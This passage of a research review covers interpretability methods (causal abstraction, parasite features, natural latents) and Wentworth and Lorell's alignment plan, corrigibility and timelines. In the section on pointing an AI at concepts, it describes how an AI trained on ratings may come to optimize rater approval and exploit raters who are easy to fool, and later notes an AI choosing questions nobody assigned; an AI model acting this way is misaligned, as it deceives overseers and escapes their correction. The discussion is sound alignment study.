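2. Starting from a random rotation, rotate the base and source states, copy the chosen dimensions from source to base, rotate back and let the network finish its computation.
3. Compare the output with the high-level model's prediction, and adjust the rotation by gradient descent to bring them closer. The network's own weights stay fixed.
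4. Measure interchange intervention accuracy on new pairs of inputs.

Geiger and colleagues got 100% on both the network from the previous section that compares two pairs of objects and a language model that judged whether one sentence implies another, where the sentences differed by a single word, such as "dog" and "mammal". For the language model, the high-level model had a variable for whether the first word entails the second, but the representation they found for this variable split into a representation of each word. The language model had stored the two words side by side at that point and hadn't yet computed how they were related. The perfect score therefore didn't mean that it had a separate concept of entailment there. The variables in the object-comparing network didn't split in this way.

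### Results on language models

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for methods of this kind. One task consists of four-option multiple-choice questions, such as what colour a brown box is. The high-level model finds the position of the right option, then looks up its letter. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, distributed alignment search averaged 77% accuracy across layers for the position variable and reached 91% in the best layer. The corresponding figures were 66% and 73% for the best selection of neurons, and 58% and 65% for the best selection of sparse autoencoder features, so the autoencoder was no improvement on neurons for this purpose.

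Distributed alignment search did badly on addition. When people add 17 and 25, they carry a one and get 42. If you replace that carry with the carry from 30 + 47, which is zero, the high-level model predicts 32. The search matched such predictions only 65% of the time in Llama's best layer, and did no better than chance in Gemma 2 2B. Mueller and colleagues suggested that the models might have no carry variable, or might store it in a way that no rotation can isolate.

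The method can also be put to a more demanding use, predicting what a model will do on unfamiliar inputs. Huang, Tao and colleagues tried this with Llama 3 8B on five tasks in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025). In one task, the model judges whether a price lies between two limits. They located the relevant variables using ordinary prices, then changed the currency format, which made the model less accurate. For each new question, they inserted the variable's value into the model's processing of old questions that it had answered correctly. If the outputs changed as the high-level model predicted, they expected the answer to the new question to be right. This ranked a right answer above a wrong one 86% of the time, compared with 63% for the model's own confidence. It was the best method in eight of the ten settings with altered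 inputs.

This is better evidence than a high accuracy score alone, because the new inputs were not used in the search. The advantage was smaller for general knowledge questions. These share little except their multiple-choice format, so nobody could write down more than a fragment of the algorithm.

### The non-linear representation dilemma

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be a rotation. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it, under fairly weak assumptions. The two most important are that the network never gives two inputs the same internal state and that, for each possible output, every layer has some state that leads to it. The map can then act like a lookup table, recovering the whole input from the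 state and assigning each combination of swapped values to a state that produces whatever answer the algorithm requires. The other assumptions are that the inputs can be listed, that the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, and that it solves the task.

The experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that couldn't do the task. Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation with an invertible neural network and trained it the same way. On the object-comparing task, rotations had matched the last layer poorly, as if the variables were no longer there. The neural network map matched every layer almost perfectly, and scored over 80% on a network with random weights.

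They also studied Pythia, a family of small language models. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it away, the model should predict that it goes to Juana. The proposed algorithm uses the order in which the names appear to choose the answer. The flexible map gave near-perfect scores for untrained models of every size. For the largest, with 410 million parameters, the score stayed near-perfect throughout training, even though the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. The rotation's score rose roughly in line with the model's ability.

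An untrained network isn't carrying out an algorithm for deciding who got the mango, so the map must be solving the task itself. If you allow any map, then, success is no evidence that the network uses the algorithm, but if you allow only rotations, you may miss concepts that the network stores in some other way. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entrants who used non-linear methods substantially improved on the benchmark's scores for locating variables, but the higher scores could mean either that they found more of the network's variables or that they just fitted the test better.

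### Generalization and simpler maps

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Jacqueline Harding and Thomas Icard accept the theorem and hold that such a network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, since you can use the map to control it. But they argue that a good explanation should also predict what the network will do in new situations, which a contrived map is unlikely to do. An experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports this argument, because the flexible map failed when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences. The positive results with altered currency formats also support it.

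I find this reply convincing, but it makes the choice of test inputs very important. The flexible maps for untrained networks did generalize to new sentences that used familiar names, so a test that only held back some of the same kind of data would have missed the problem.

Restricting the map is less reliable than it first appeared. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) restricted it to a rotation followed by an invertible linear transformation of just two dimensions. They tested Pythia 1B for a rule that no competent model follows, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, as in "the woman next to the counter are". The model has one direction that separates masculine from feminine subjects and another that makes plural verbs more or less likely. The trained map joined the two, so copying the "gender" variable from a sentence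 about a woman made a plural verb more likely. A parasite feature is a false variable like this one, which links a direction that distinguishes inputs to an unrelated direction that changes outputs.

The same thing happened with addition in Llama 3.1 8B. One direction separated sums with a carry from sums without one, and another raised or lowered the answer by ten. The slightly more flexible map seemed to find a carry variable that rotations had not found. But when the researchers removed the two dimensions it occupied, accuracy only fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. Networks can sometimes compensate for missing parts, so this doesn't prove that the model ignores those dimensions, but it is strong evidence that the carry variable was spurious. The researchers also proved that rotations alone can produce parasite features under stricter conditions.

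One way to detect parasitic cases is to check where the model's natural states lie. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, the natural states for singular subjects already lie in the region that produces singular verbs, and likewise for plurals. In the parasitic cases, the natural states all lay in a region where small movements had no effect, and the intervention had to push them out of it in an unrelated direction. Another way is to ask whether the network could reach the altered state by itself, a question that *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examines. In the adding network, replacing S gives exactly the state the network would have on the inputs 4, 6, 3, but replacing h₁ alone gives a state that no three whole numbers would produce.

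### Causal abstraction and natural latents side by side

| | Natural latents | Causal abstraction |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a concept | A variable that makes parts of the world independent and that each part reveals | A variable in an algorithm that predicts how the network responds to interventions |
| What you must supply | Observables, such as two regions of space | An algorithm, a place to look and a type of map |
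| What the claim is about | The statistics of the world, as an agent models them | The network's mechanism |
| Guarantee between two agents | One agent's concept is a function of the other's, if their predictions match | None in advance |
| What you can measure today | Errors in small or artificial cases | Interchange intervention accuracy in language models |

The two definitions pick out different things. If x, y and z are independent random numbers, S isn't a natural latent over x and y, because you can't work it out from either one, but it is the variable that explains how the network adds. A network can also contain information that it never uses for a task, such as a subject's gender when it is choosing between "is" and "are". Wentworth and Lorell's theorems are about whether the information is there. An engineer who wants to change an AI's behaviour by editing a concept needs to know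 whether the network uses it, which is what causal abstraction is about.

Causal abstraction requires a hypothesis, which is a serious drawback if an AI has concepts that nobody has thought of. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) notes that the researcher has to supply the high-level model or the proposed match, and *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) attempts to remove this requirement. With the natural latent conditions, nobody has to guess the concept, but someone still has to choose the observables, which was one of the main obstacles in the doorstep camera example.

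Causal abstraction can compare two agents only by what researchers have already found in each. If the same algorithm passes the tests in two networks, that is some evidence that they share its variables. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses causal abstraction to make such comparisons, and notes that two causal models can have more than one valid map between them. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) showed that one network can match several different algorithms. So two research teams could study the same AI, get perfect scores on the tests and still disagree about its concepts.

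Wentworth and Lorell offer a guarantee before anyone looks inside the network, but the lookup-table argument applies to it too. If a layer keeps all the information in its input, then every function of the input is also a function of the layer's state, including every human concept that the input determines. Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that an untrained transformer, the type of network behind most language models, almost certainly does keep all this information, if you ignore rounding. The guarantee would therefore hold just as well for random weights. We can use it to learn what a network has learned only if we apply it to a latent that has discarded much of the input.

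Allowing only simple translations doesn't fix this either. The doorstep network represents day by having exactly one of two units on. No single direction separates day from night, so a search limited to rotations could miss a concept that the theorem guarantees is present.

### What factored space models would add

Causal abstraction puts the detailed and the abstract variables in separate causal models and connects them with a map. A causal graph can't faithfully include a variable together with an exact function of it, but a factored space can. Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Factored Space Models* that this limit of causal graphs is the reason for the separation.

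Histories might identify a layer's basic variables without anyone having to propose an algorithm, as they do in the adding network. Let x, y and z be the factors. The history of S is {x, y}, while the history of each hidden unit is {x, y, z}. In Garrabrant's sense, S comes before both units, although you compute it from them, and it is structurally independent of z. Everything you can compute from the hidden state is a function of S and z. Apart from constants, the only such variables with a smaller history than the units are those that depend on S alone or z alone. The histories therefore identify S and z as the layer's basic variables.

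They would also explain why it makes sense to intervene on S. Many pairs of x and y add up to 10, but the output is the same for all of them. This is the weaker of the two conditions Garrabrant gave for imagining that a variable had a different value.

The example is easy because the factors are known and independent. In a language model, someone would have to find them first. Histories also describe what a variable depends on, not how the network uses it later. S would have the same history even if the output layer ignored it.

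### Could the approaches work together?

Researchers could use natural latents to choose the variables and interchange interventions to test them. They would choose observables, look for a latent with small mediation and redundancy errors, and work out a map from the network's state to that latent. They would then fix the map before running the interventions. Lookup tables and parasite features both arise when researchers train the map to make interventions succeed, whereas a map based only on the statistics would not be fitted to the test. It would be unlikely, for example, to assign a subject's gender to the direction that controls verbs, since that direction carries no information about gender.

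Nobody seems to have published an attempt. The nearest comparison is the benchmark's test of sparse autoencoders, which also propose features without reference to an algorithm. Researchers then used the algorithm to choose among those features, which scored well below distributed alignment search. Natural latents might do better, but researchers would first need a way to estimate the two errors in a large network. Redundancy could also be a problem. If several parts of the network's state indicate that it is day, changing only one of them makes it inconsistent with the others, and the output might not change.

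A natural latent also doesn't specify what should stay the same when you change it. Suppose a network is given a picture of a doorstep with a visitor by day, and you want to change day to night inside the network. Unit A is on, because there is a visitor, and unit B is off. Turning B on gives a visitor at night, while turning A off gives an empty doorstep at night, and the natural latent doesn't determine which to choose. Condensation would add a second latent for the doorstep half of the picture, but that latent could be either unit, since each determines whether there is a visitor once you know whether it is day. Someone has to specify that the visitor should stay, which is the kind of hypothesis that causal abstraction requires at the start.

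## Could natural latents point an AI at human values?

Natural latents could help show that an AI has the concepts people use to express their values, but Wentworth and Lorell have no theorem about how to make the AI act on those concepts. In 2024, they published three less formal pieces on related problems: a model of what human values are, a partial theory of how words get their meanings, and a proposal about what makes an AI easy to correct. Readers of Wentworth's 2025 update doubted both that an AI would share the right concepts and that anyone could rewrite a mind's goals.

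### The argument in five claims

In *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), the route from natural concepts to human values depends on five claims:

1. People's values are about things they represent with concepts, such as trees, friends and pain.
2. These concepts are natural latents, at least approximately.
3. A capable AI's model of the world contains the same concepts.
4. Researchers can find the concepts inside the AI and build a good target out of them.
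5. The AI has a general problem-solving process, and researchers can point it at that target.

The theorems mainly support the claim that the AI has the concepts. If a person's concept is natural and the assumptions behind Wentworth and Lorell's translation guarantee hold, the AI's latents determine the concept. To find out whether a concept such as "friend" or "pain" is natural, someone would have to measure its mediation and redundancy errors. The theorems can show that the AI has a concept, but they don't otherwise help researchers find it. They also don't cover what human values are or how an AI chooses its goals.

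Wentworth also treats it as an assumption that trained systems tend to develop a general problem-solving process. If they do, he thinks a good enough theory of abstraction would remove the main obstacle to redirecting that process. He still expects the theory to make interpretability much more powerful if they don't.

### What human values are

Someone who says "I thought I wanted to be a manager, but I hated it" is describing a mistaken belief about their own values. In *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, Wentworth and Lorell (2024) take remarks like this as a sign that people have an internal picture of their values and update it as they learn. But facts about the world don't tell you what to want, so it is unclear what could count as evidence about values. They suggest that the evidence is the brain's reward signals, such as pleasure and disgust. On this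 view, reward isn't value itself, but you learn about your values from it the way you learn about anything else from evidence.

Their example is a first taste of escamoles, a Mexican dish of ant larvae. The food tastes good, so you start to value it. Then someone tells you what it is, you feel disgusted, and your estimate of its value falls. Someone else tells you it is healthy, and your estimate rises because you already value health, even though you felt no new reward. Finally, you realize that you would feel disgust at putting any insect in your mouth, so the disgust is weak evidence about your values, and you undo part of the drop it caused.

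Statisticians call this last step explaining away. Suppose you are 50% sure that you value escamoles, and you would feel disgust 10% of the time if you did and 80% if you didn't. Feeling disgust then lowers your confidence to 11%. But if you also have an automatic aversion to insects, which would cause disgust 90% of the time whatever your values were, your confidence falls only to 48%.

A follow-up, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* (2024), explains what these beliefs are about. Harry Potter doesn't exist, but you can be right or wrong about him, because the books and films are much easier to predict if you think of them as showing one boy. Wentworth and Lorell hold that your values are real to the extent that treating your reward signals as coming from one consistent set of values makes them easier to predict. They admit this is an empirical claim. If rewards don't fit such a pattern,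 then sceptics are right that people have no underlying values to discover.

The same test distinguishes a change in your values from a change in your beliefs about them. Your values have changed if two sets of values describe your rewards better than one, as can happen when ageing or having children alters your rewards for years. If you think you want power, then find that you are squeamish about hurting people to get it, only your beliefs have changed, provided you would have felt that way all along. A drug rush is neither kind of change, because you know that drugs interfere with reward signals, just as you would blame the television and not the programme if half the screen turned blue.

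According to *The Plan − 2024 Update* (2024), this work resolved all of Wentworth's most pressing confusions about what type of thing human values are. However, it is a model and includes no theorem or experiment. It is convincing for food but harder to apply to influences that people don't recognize. One reader described a child whose friends have a strict work ethic and who comes to feel good about dutiful work. The reader couldn't always tell in hindsight whether to endorse the results of such influences. Another reader pointed out that some drug users say they love the drug, not that it has hijacked their reward system, so what counts as interference may depend on a person's self-image.

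This is a problem for alignment because an AI that talks to people every day could change what they find rewarding. People might not know to discount the effect of a new form of persuasion the way they discount a drug rush. Under the model, they would then mistake the AI's influence for a discovery about their values, or for a real change in those values.

Wentworth and Lorell's model has a suitable form for values to be natural latents, but they don't show that values are. Your values would be like the kind of coin in the bag from earlier sections, and your rewards would be like the flips. If two large batches of rewards each revealed your values and were otherwise unrelated, your values would be a natural latent over the batches. But the translation guarantee applies only to observables that the AI also models. An AI learns mostly from what people write and do, and Wentworth and Lorell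 warn that statements and choices are imperfect proxies for values. If these don't settle what someone values, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the AI represents those values.

### Which concepts words refer to

Most people would describe a target for an AI in words, so it matters which latents the words refer to. In *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, Wentworth and Lorell (2024) argue that because people understand each other, a word must call up latents in different people's heads that match in some sense. The speed at which babies learn words suggests that the list of possible meanings is also short. Suppose a child's visual input consisted of a million bits, and a word could stand for any way of sorting such inputs into two groups. The child would need 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ bits to identify the right meaning, vastly more than the number of atoms in the known universe.

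Wentworth and Lorell propose that words refer to natural latents, and they tried this idea on a standard dataset of about 150 irises with four measurements per flower. They ran a clustering program twice from different starting points and called the results Alice and Bob. The program assumes that the measurements are independent within each cluster, so the mediation error is zero. To estimate redundancy, they left out one measurement at a time and calculated how much information about a flower's cluster they lost. The losses came to 0.168 bits for Alice and 0.246 bits for Bob. Even with all four measurements, an average of 0.099 bits of uncertainty about a flower's cluster remained in each run.

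These figures bound how much uncertainty remains about one program's label for a flower once you know the other's:

- Alice's label given Bob's: 0.168 + 0.099 + 0.099 = 0.366 bits
- Bob's label given Alice's: 0.246 + 0.099 + 0.099 = 0.444 bits

The actual uncertainty about either person's label, given the other's, was 0.222 bits, compared with about 1.57 bits for someone who knew neither. So Alice's and Bob's clusters mostly matched, and the bounds were about twice the actual uncertainty.

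However, the bounds assume that Alice and Bob make identical predictions about new flowers. Their predictions differed slightly, and Wentworth and Lorell had no way to allow for agents that almost agree. Alice and Bob also started with the same four measurements. Wentworth is usually willing to assume only that different minds agree about which things are close together in space and time, and he would like to derive shared measurements from that.

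*Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* applies the theorems to a toy model that covers very little of language. Wentworth and Lorell say the model's cluster labels are clearly not rich enough to represent most everyday words. They also sketch a looser model of solid objects and how they move, such as a teacup in free fall. Neither model is close to representing words like "harm" or "consent".

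### Love, humour and reflection

One reader of the 2025 update argued that some concepts depend on the design of the mind that has them. Love, humour and probably consciousness may be natural for people but much less natural for an AI. If so, an AI wouldn't arrive at these concepts from its environment alone, whereas any observer of a box of gas would arrive at the concept of temperature.

This objection seems weaker for an AI that learns from human data. People are part of such an AI's environment, and it doesn't need a sense of humour to predict what they will laugh at. If humour were redundant over several people's reactions to the same joke, and explained what those reactions had in common, the theorems would apply to it. But humour might not be a natural latent even among people, because the things they find funny could have little in common.

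The same reader made a second point that is harder to answer. People's values develop as they learn and reflect, and how those values develop may depend on how people's minds work. An AI could start with the ordinary human concept of fairness but reflect on it differently and end up with a concept people would reject.

The reader concluded that the AI needs an indirect target, such as coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. But this doesn't look like a simple concept that an AI would learn by itself, and the reader couldn't see how to point a search at it even if someone taught it to the AI. Natural latents offer little help here because the theorems start from observables, and nobody can observe the results of reflection that hasn't happened yet.

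### Having a concept and pointing at it

In the same discussion, another reader distinguished between an AI having human concepts and people being able to point at those concepts. An AI with a more human-like mind would be more likely to have them, but they would be no easier for people to point at.

*The Plan − 2023 Version* describes how training on human ratings, one way of trying to point an AI at a concept, could fail in two steps. Suppose an AI has separate concepts for "what people want" and "what raters will approve of". They agree on most training examples, but approval fits the ratings better wherever the raters make mistakes, so training may lead the AI to optimize for approval. Later, the AI may face situations where the raters are much easier to fool, and optimizing for approval would then lead to very different actions than optimizing for what people want. Both concepts could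 be natural, so more agreement between human and AI concepts wouldn't fix this.

The raters may also be wrong about their own values. Wentworth imagines someone who keeps saying they love something that makes them miserable, and who rewards an AI for providing it. More training won't correct the mistake if the person never notices it.

Researchers could try to avoid these problems by writing the target directly into the AI. Some existing methods do this for individual facts or relations. They find a simple component of the network's weights that seems to represent the fact or relation, then add a small correction to it. Wentworth thinks these methods are unreliable because the components represent several unrelated things at once.

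A different approach is to find something in the world that behaves like an agent, infer its goal and have the AI pursue that goal. Wentworth tested a very simplified version of this on equations that describe how *E. coli* bacteria steer towards chemicals. He searched the equations for a basic probabilistic model in which one hidden cause explains several independent clues. The equations for matching the model to the bacterium were simple enough to solve, but the results were extremely unstable because the data left too many ways to match the two.

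Wentworth concluded that the usual definition of an agent leaves out constraints that people rely on without noticing. One such constraint might be that the variables in an agent's model correspond to real things around it. Natural latents could help state this constraint precisely, which might be their most useful contribution to finding an agent's values. But nobody seems to have repeated the test with the constraint added.

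### Can anyone rewrite a mind's goals?

Even if researchers found the right concept, they would still need somewhere in the AI to put it. Another reader of the 2025 update thought that retargeting a search to human values made no sense, because values are spread through a whole mind. They include habits, drives, principles and an understanding of what things are for, all of which work only together. Replacing them with a precise new set might be about as hard as writing a new mind. The reader expected the first human-level AI systems to be equally messy, with no clear division between what they value and what they understand.

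One reply was that people can imagine having completely different goals and make plans for them that aren't much worse than their usual plans. A crime novelist, for example, can plan a careful murder without wanting anyone dead. The ability to plan therefore seems separable from the planner's own goals, at least for short periods. An edit that could start this kind of thinking and prevent it from stopping would redirect a lot of problem-solving ability.

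The same reader added that minds often solve a hard problem by breaking it into easier ones. If a mind uses one general process to solve them all, that process must constantly accept new targets, and researchers might be able to intervene at the point where it receives them.

The critic agreed that edits with short-lived effects might be possible. After perhaps a century or more of research in philosophy and neuroscience, someone might be able to make a person work on a particular mathematics problem for ten minutes. To consider whether an effect could last, the critic imagined a clever person living on a desert island for 50 years with plenty of supplies, and asked whether a small edit on the first day could make them spend a large part of those years on one hard problem in number theory.

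At some point, this person would wonder why they were working on the problem. You could try to remove their ability to ask, but solving a hard problem involves asking which questions are worth pursuing, and you would probably damage that ability too. Otherwise, the edit has to give the person a reason to continue. The critic considered three:

- False memories could convince the person that hidden overseers will take them home once they solve the problem. But if you can invent a convincing scheme for checking the answer and rewarding it, you could usually offer that scheme for real, and then you don't need the edit.
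- A deep interest in the problem might be enough for a mathematician who already finds it appealing. If the problem is unfamiliar, the person has few related interests for you to strengthen. Working out which interests would help could be a large part of solving the problem.
- An invented religion could make the problem sacred, but it would face a combination of the same difficulties.

After thinking about these cases for a few hours, the critic became somewhat more optimistic about well-defined research problems, if losing about nine-tenths of the person's effort was acceptable. Repeated edits over the 50 years also seemed more promising than a single one. But human values are a stranger target than a mathematics problem, and the edit to an AI would have to keep working despite everything the AI later learned or became.

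The island example is a good argument against assuming that every planner has a replaceable goal. It is weaker evidence about AI, because researchers can copy a network, try thousands of edits and undo the ones that fail, which nobody can do with a brain. An AI might also have a neater structure than a person. Even then, replacing the goal might not be enough. A route planner, for example, may use estimates of how far each junction is from the destination. If you change the destination but keep the old estimates, it will search in the wrong places. Some planners can calculate new estimates for any goal, but a trained network might have learned many shortcuts that suit only its old goals.

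The experiments on causal abstraction show that researchers can change some of the variables a language model uses to produce a single answer, such as the position of the right option in a multiple-choice question. This is weak evidence that they could change a long-term goal, which would affect many decisions in unfamiliar situations. Parasite features also suggest that researchers might think they had changed a model's goal when they had only changed its behaviour in the situations they tested.

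### Aiming for a good tool

An AI might not need to represent all of human values if it were corrigible, meaning that people could reliably correct it. In *Corrigibility = Tool-ness?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2024) propose that a thing is corrigible to the extent that people can usefully think of it as a tool. Their standard example is a screwdriver.

The argument starts from how people plan. Someone who decides to decorate a flat with paintings may put off deciding how to attach them to the walls. Many different plans have similar gaps, and a tool makes it easy to fill a whole class of them. Because the rest of the plan varies from case to case, a good tool has to fill the gap without disturbing anything else. A screwdriver that shot flames out of its handle would still turn screws, but you couldn't use it in a wooden house. You also need to see what a tool is doing and correct it as you go.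 If a drill gives no sign that the resistance has suddenly increased, you will strip screws and crack wood.

This differs from giving an AI an ultimate goal. When you set out to buy yoghurt, you take for granted that you shouldn't spend all your savings or get yourself killed on the way. Wentworth and Lorell's best guess is that unstated conditions like these are part of what makes something a subproblem. An ultimate goal doesn't include them, so an AI whose only goal was to buy yoghurt would have no reason to respect them.

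A tool-like AI leaves the user to decide what they want and break the work into suitable pieces. Wentworth and Lorell say you couldn't just ask it to solve alignment, because a tool can't perform a task its user is confused about. This is a serious limitation for anyone who hopes to hand most alignment research over to AI.

The account of tools is a proposal, and its connection to natural latents is still mostly a hope. People need only a few examples to agree on what a tool is for, which suggests they are recognizing a real pattern in the world. Wentworth and Lorell would like to describe that pattern mathematically and prove that systems which fit it are safe. They list several parts of this as open problems, including what counts as a side effect. That depends on how people divide their plans into subproblems, which nobody has described mathematically either.

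One reader objected that a corrigible AI might not act like a tool, since it might carry out sweeping, one-off projects with many side effects, and that a tool-like AI might be hard to correct. Another reader thought side effects were acceptable if the AI's operators knew about them and had approved them in advance.

Tools are still an easier target than human values in one respect, because a tool only needs to do short, bounded tasks, and both sides of the island argument thought that a mind might be redirected for those. This advantage shrinks as the tasks get longer. An AI that spends months on one research problem has to choose many of its own questions, and like the person on the island, it may start to choose questions that nobody gave it.

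## How have the researchers judged their own progress and changed their plans?

Wentworth has reviewed his alignment plan at the end of every year since 2021. He grew more pessimistic about the chance of a good outcome between 2022 and 2024, and in 2025 he and Lorell moved away from applying natural latents and began looking for a new piece of theory. Garrabrant doesn't seem to have published similar reviews, so the closest equivalent for factored sets is MIRI's explanation of why it parted with his team.

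*The Plan − 2023 Version*, *The Plan − 2024 Update* and *The Plan − 2025 Update* compare as follows:

| | End of 2023 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed progress | Natural latents, which handle approximation and finite systems | More theory of natural latents, a model of human values, proposals about meaning and tools | Natural latents as the first solid piece of a future theory |
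| Admitted failures and gaps | No account of abstraction without uncertainty, as in pure mathematics | An image editor that taught them little, and nothing notable on fluids | No account of how to represent concepts, what laws relate them, or how networks store them |
| Next step | Apply the theory to an image generator and build a product | Another project with an image generator | Find the next piece of theory |
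| Chance of a good outcome | No overall figure | Below 50% | No figure |
| Time available | No forecast | About 10 years, or 2–3 years | No forecast |

The 2025 review leaves out the proof about resampling that failed that autumn, although Wentworth and Lorell had already acknowledged the flaw publicly.

Before the first of these three reviews, Wentworth thought there was a better than even chance that people could align AI in 10 to 15 years, according to the notes for *The Plan (to align AI), with John Wentworth*, a January 2023 episode of The Bayesian Conspiracy podcast. The 2024 figure measures something slightly different, the chance of a good outcome by any route, but the direction of the change is clear.

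### Giving up on the wider field

Much of Wentworth's early optimism depended on other people. In 2021, he predicted that alignment would become "paradigmatic" within five years, meaning that researchers would go from not knowing which questions to ask to having a general roadmap and a shared set of tools. He expected this to speed up progress a lot. In *The Plan − 2022 Update*, he tentatively thought he could now see the outline of this paradigm, and he was slightly more optimistic overall.

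By the end of 2024, Wentworth had largely given up on this hope, and he lowered his probability of a good outcome as a result. The original five-year forecast ends in December 2026. It seems to have failed, at least for the kind of theory he had in mind, since only a handful of people work on natural latents.

He and Lorell therefore planned to do more of the work themselves and to rely on fewer people for narrower projects. Later events fit this plan quite well, as other people did two narrow, well-defined jobs. Gillen and Harwood found the flaw in the resampling proof, and other contributors have since tightened the bound in Lorell's computer-checked proof.

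In 2024, Wentworth and Lorell estimated that they needed to become three to four times more productive to feel they were basically on track. Wentworth said working with Lorell had already tripled his productivity, so being on track would mean working at roughly nine to twelve times his solo pace. He thought this was plausible, especially if a product gave them regular feedback, but not easy. He also said their results far exceeded what he would have expected in 2020 from two people.

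He gave no new estimate in 2025, and no product had supplied the feedback. In his outline for that year, he mentions getting feedback by checking the mathematics against ordinary physical systems, but he no longer mentions users. One reader told him he didn't seem to be making much progress, given how close he believed he was. The reader hadn't followed the research in detail since mid-2024, so this is weak evidence. But the estimate is hard to check, because a single good idea can save years of ordinary work.

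In *The Plan*, Wentworth expected most of the work to go into crossing the gap between theory and practice, which he thought would be very hard only the first few times. He compared this to solid-state electronics, where new devices became much easier to invent once the first field-effect transistor worked. When a reader asked him in 2024 how the difficulty compared with his expectations, he said it was about the same. That answer is reasonable if the first crossing is the hardest, but by the end of 2025 he and Lorell had gone back to theory without having crossed the gap.

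### Two scenarios for the time available

Wentworth's forecasts at the end of 2024 depended on whether AI would soon reach "criticality", the point where it can improve itself autonomously and in more than narrow ways. OpenAI had recently introduced o1 and o3, models that reason at length before they answer. He considered two scenarios:

- If the excitement about these models was overblown, AI was probably still one breakthrough away from criticality, on the scale of the transformer. That would take about ten years. In this scenario, he also thought an AI winter, a period of falling interest and investment, was likely "in the next year or so".
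- If the excitement was justified, criticality was probably two to three years away. Any good outcome would then probably require handing a lot of alignment research to AI.

His median guess was that the excitement was very overblown, though he wasn't very confident.

No AI winter came in 2025 or 2026. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, scepticism about short timelines grew for a period in 2025, but in early 2026 many experts began to predict an imminent intelligence explosion. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The automated coder milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

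Wentworth's forecast of a winter was conditional, so the absence of a winter doesn't make the forecast wrong, but it does count against the slow scenario. Suppose someone gave that scenario a 60% probability, and put the chance of a winter by now at 60% if the scenario was true and 5% if it wasn't. Seeing no winter should lower their probability for the scenario from 60% to about 39%. These numbers are only illustrative, since Wentworth gave none. The progress of the models themselves is stronger evidence against the slow scenario. His guess that the excitement was very overblown now looks wrong.

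His other claim, that these models wouldn't reach criticality without a further breakthrough, is harder to judge. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026 AIs would succeed half the time at some software tasks that take people years or decades. But the prediction covered only tasks that are easy to check and need little original thought, and for 90% reliability the task length was more like hours or days. A system could do very well at such tasks and still fall short of improving itself in general. The fast scenario put criticality between December 2026 and December 2027, and that period has only just begun.

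At the end of 2025, a reader asked Wentworth how his timelines had changed and suggested a middle scenario of continued progress and about five years to criticality.

In 2023, Wentworth wrote that timelines would have to fall to around 18–24 months before he would change strategy a lot. He allowed that long, with a safety margin, to put together the best alignment scheme he could from whatever he and Lorell understood by then. In the fast scenario, the point with 18–24 months left fell between December 2024 and June 2026, depending on the exact date of criticality. Yet in the 2025 review he still planned to work on foundations until very late. That plan fits his rule if he still thinks the slow scenario is more likely, or has moved to something like the reader's five years. If he thinks the fast scenario is likely, the rule implies that he should already have switched.

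### Starting from physical systems

In the 2025 review, Wentworth called natural latents a major foothold on the problem of abstraction, and said one could reasonably argue that they were the only rigorous one so far. He thought he and Lorell could probably get a little further with them but would then need another foothold. He didn't know what it would look like, but he described two places to search for it.

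The "territory-first" approach looks for properties of physical systems that make some concepts fit them especially well, whatever mind uses those concepts. His main example is again the box of gas and its few conserved quantities. This approach produced the Telephone Theorem and natural latents. It can also sometimes split a summary into parts. For example, you can look for parts of an electronic circuit's high-level description that are natural over different physical chunks, which may give you separate wires and transistors.

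Wentworth listed four problems that natural latents leave open here.

The theory of natural latents does little to specify how information should be represented. It treats a temperature and an encrypted copy of it as equivalent, but the difference matters a great deal to anyone who wants to read an AI's concepts.

Natural latents might pick out the right variables, such as those in the gas law, without giving the law that relates them. Wentworth wants to know what general rules such laws follow, and how to work them out efficiently from the low-level physics.

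Filling in one small region of a fluid requires realistic surroundings first, and the same difficulty applies to any attempt to go from a summary back to a realistic example.

Engineers and scientists draw all kinds of systems, from circuits to software dependencies, as boxes joined by lines. Mathematicians call these string diagrams. Wentworth asks why the format is so common, whether it can express every natural high-level description, and if so, whether anyone can prove it.

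One reader answered the last question by saying that people draw such diagrams because they can't keep track of many interacting causes at once. Methanol freezes at −98°C, and nobody draws a diagram to explain why it doesn't freeze at −96°C, because the diagram would need too many arrows to be useful. Chemists write a simulation instead, and explain its code with a simple diagram. Another reader thought a textbook could explain a coarser fact, such as why methanol freezes at −98°C and not −108°C. If the first reader is right, these diagrams reflect the limits of human memory as much as the structure of the world, and an AI with a larger memory might not need them.

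Wentworth explored one possible next step in *Maybe Insensitive Functions are a Natural Ontology Generator?*. Take a function that turns a million input bits into one output bit, and suppose someone chose it at random from all such functions. If you know every input bit except k of them, 2ᵏ inputs are still possible, and the function's values on them are like 2ᵏ independent coin flips. Almost exactly half will be 1, so you are left with only about

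0.72 × 2⁻ᵏ bits

of information about the output. With 50 unknown bits out of a million, this is less than a quadrillionth of a bit.

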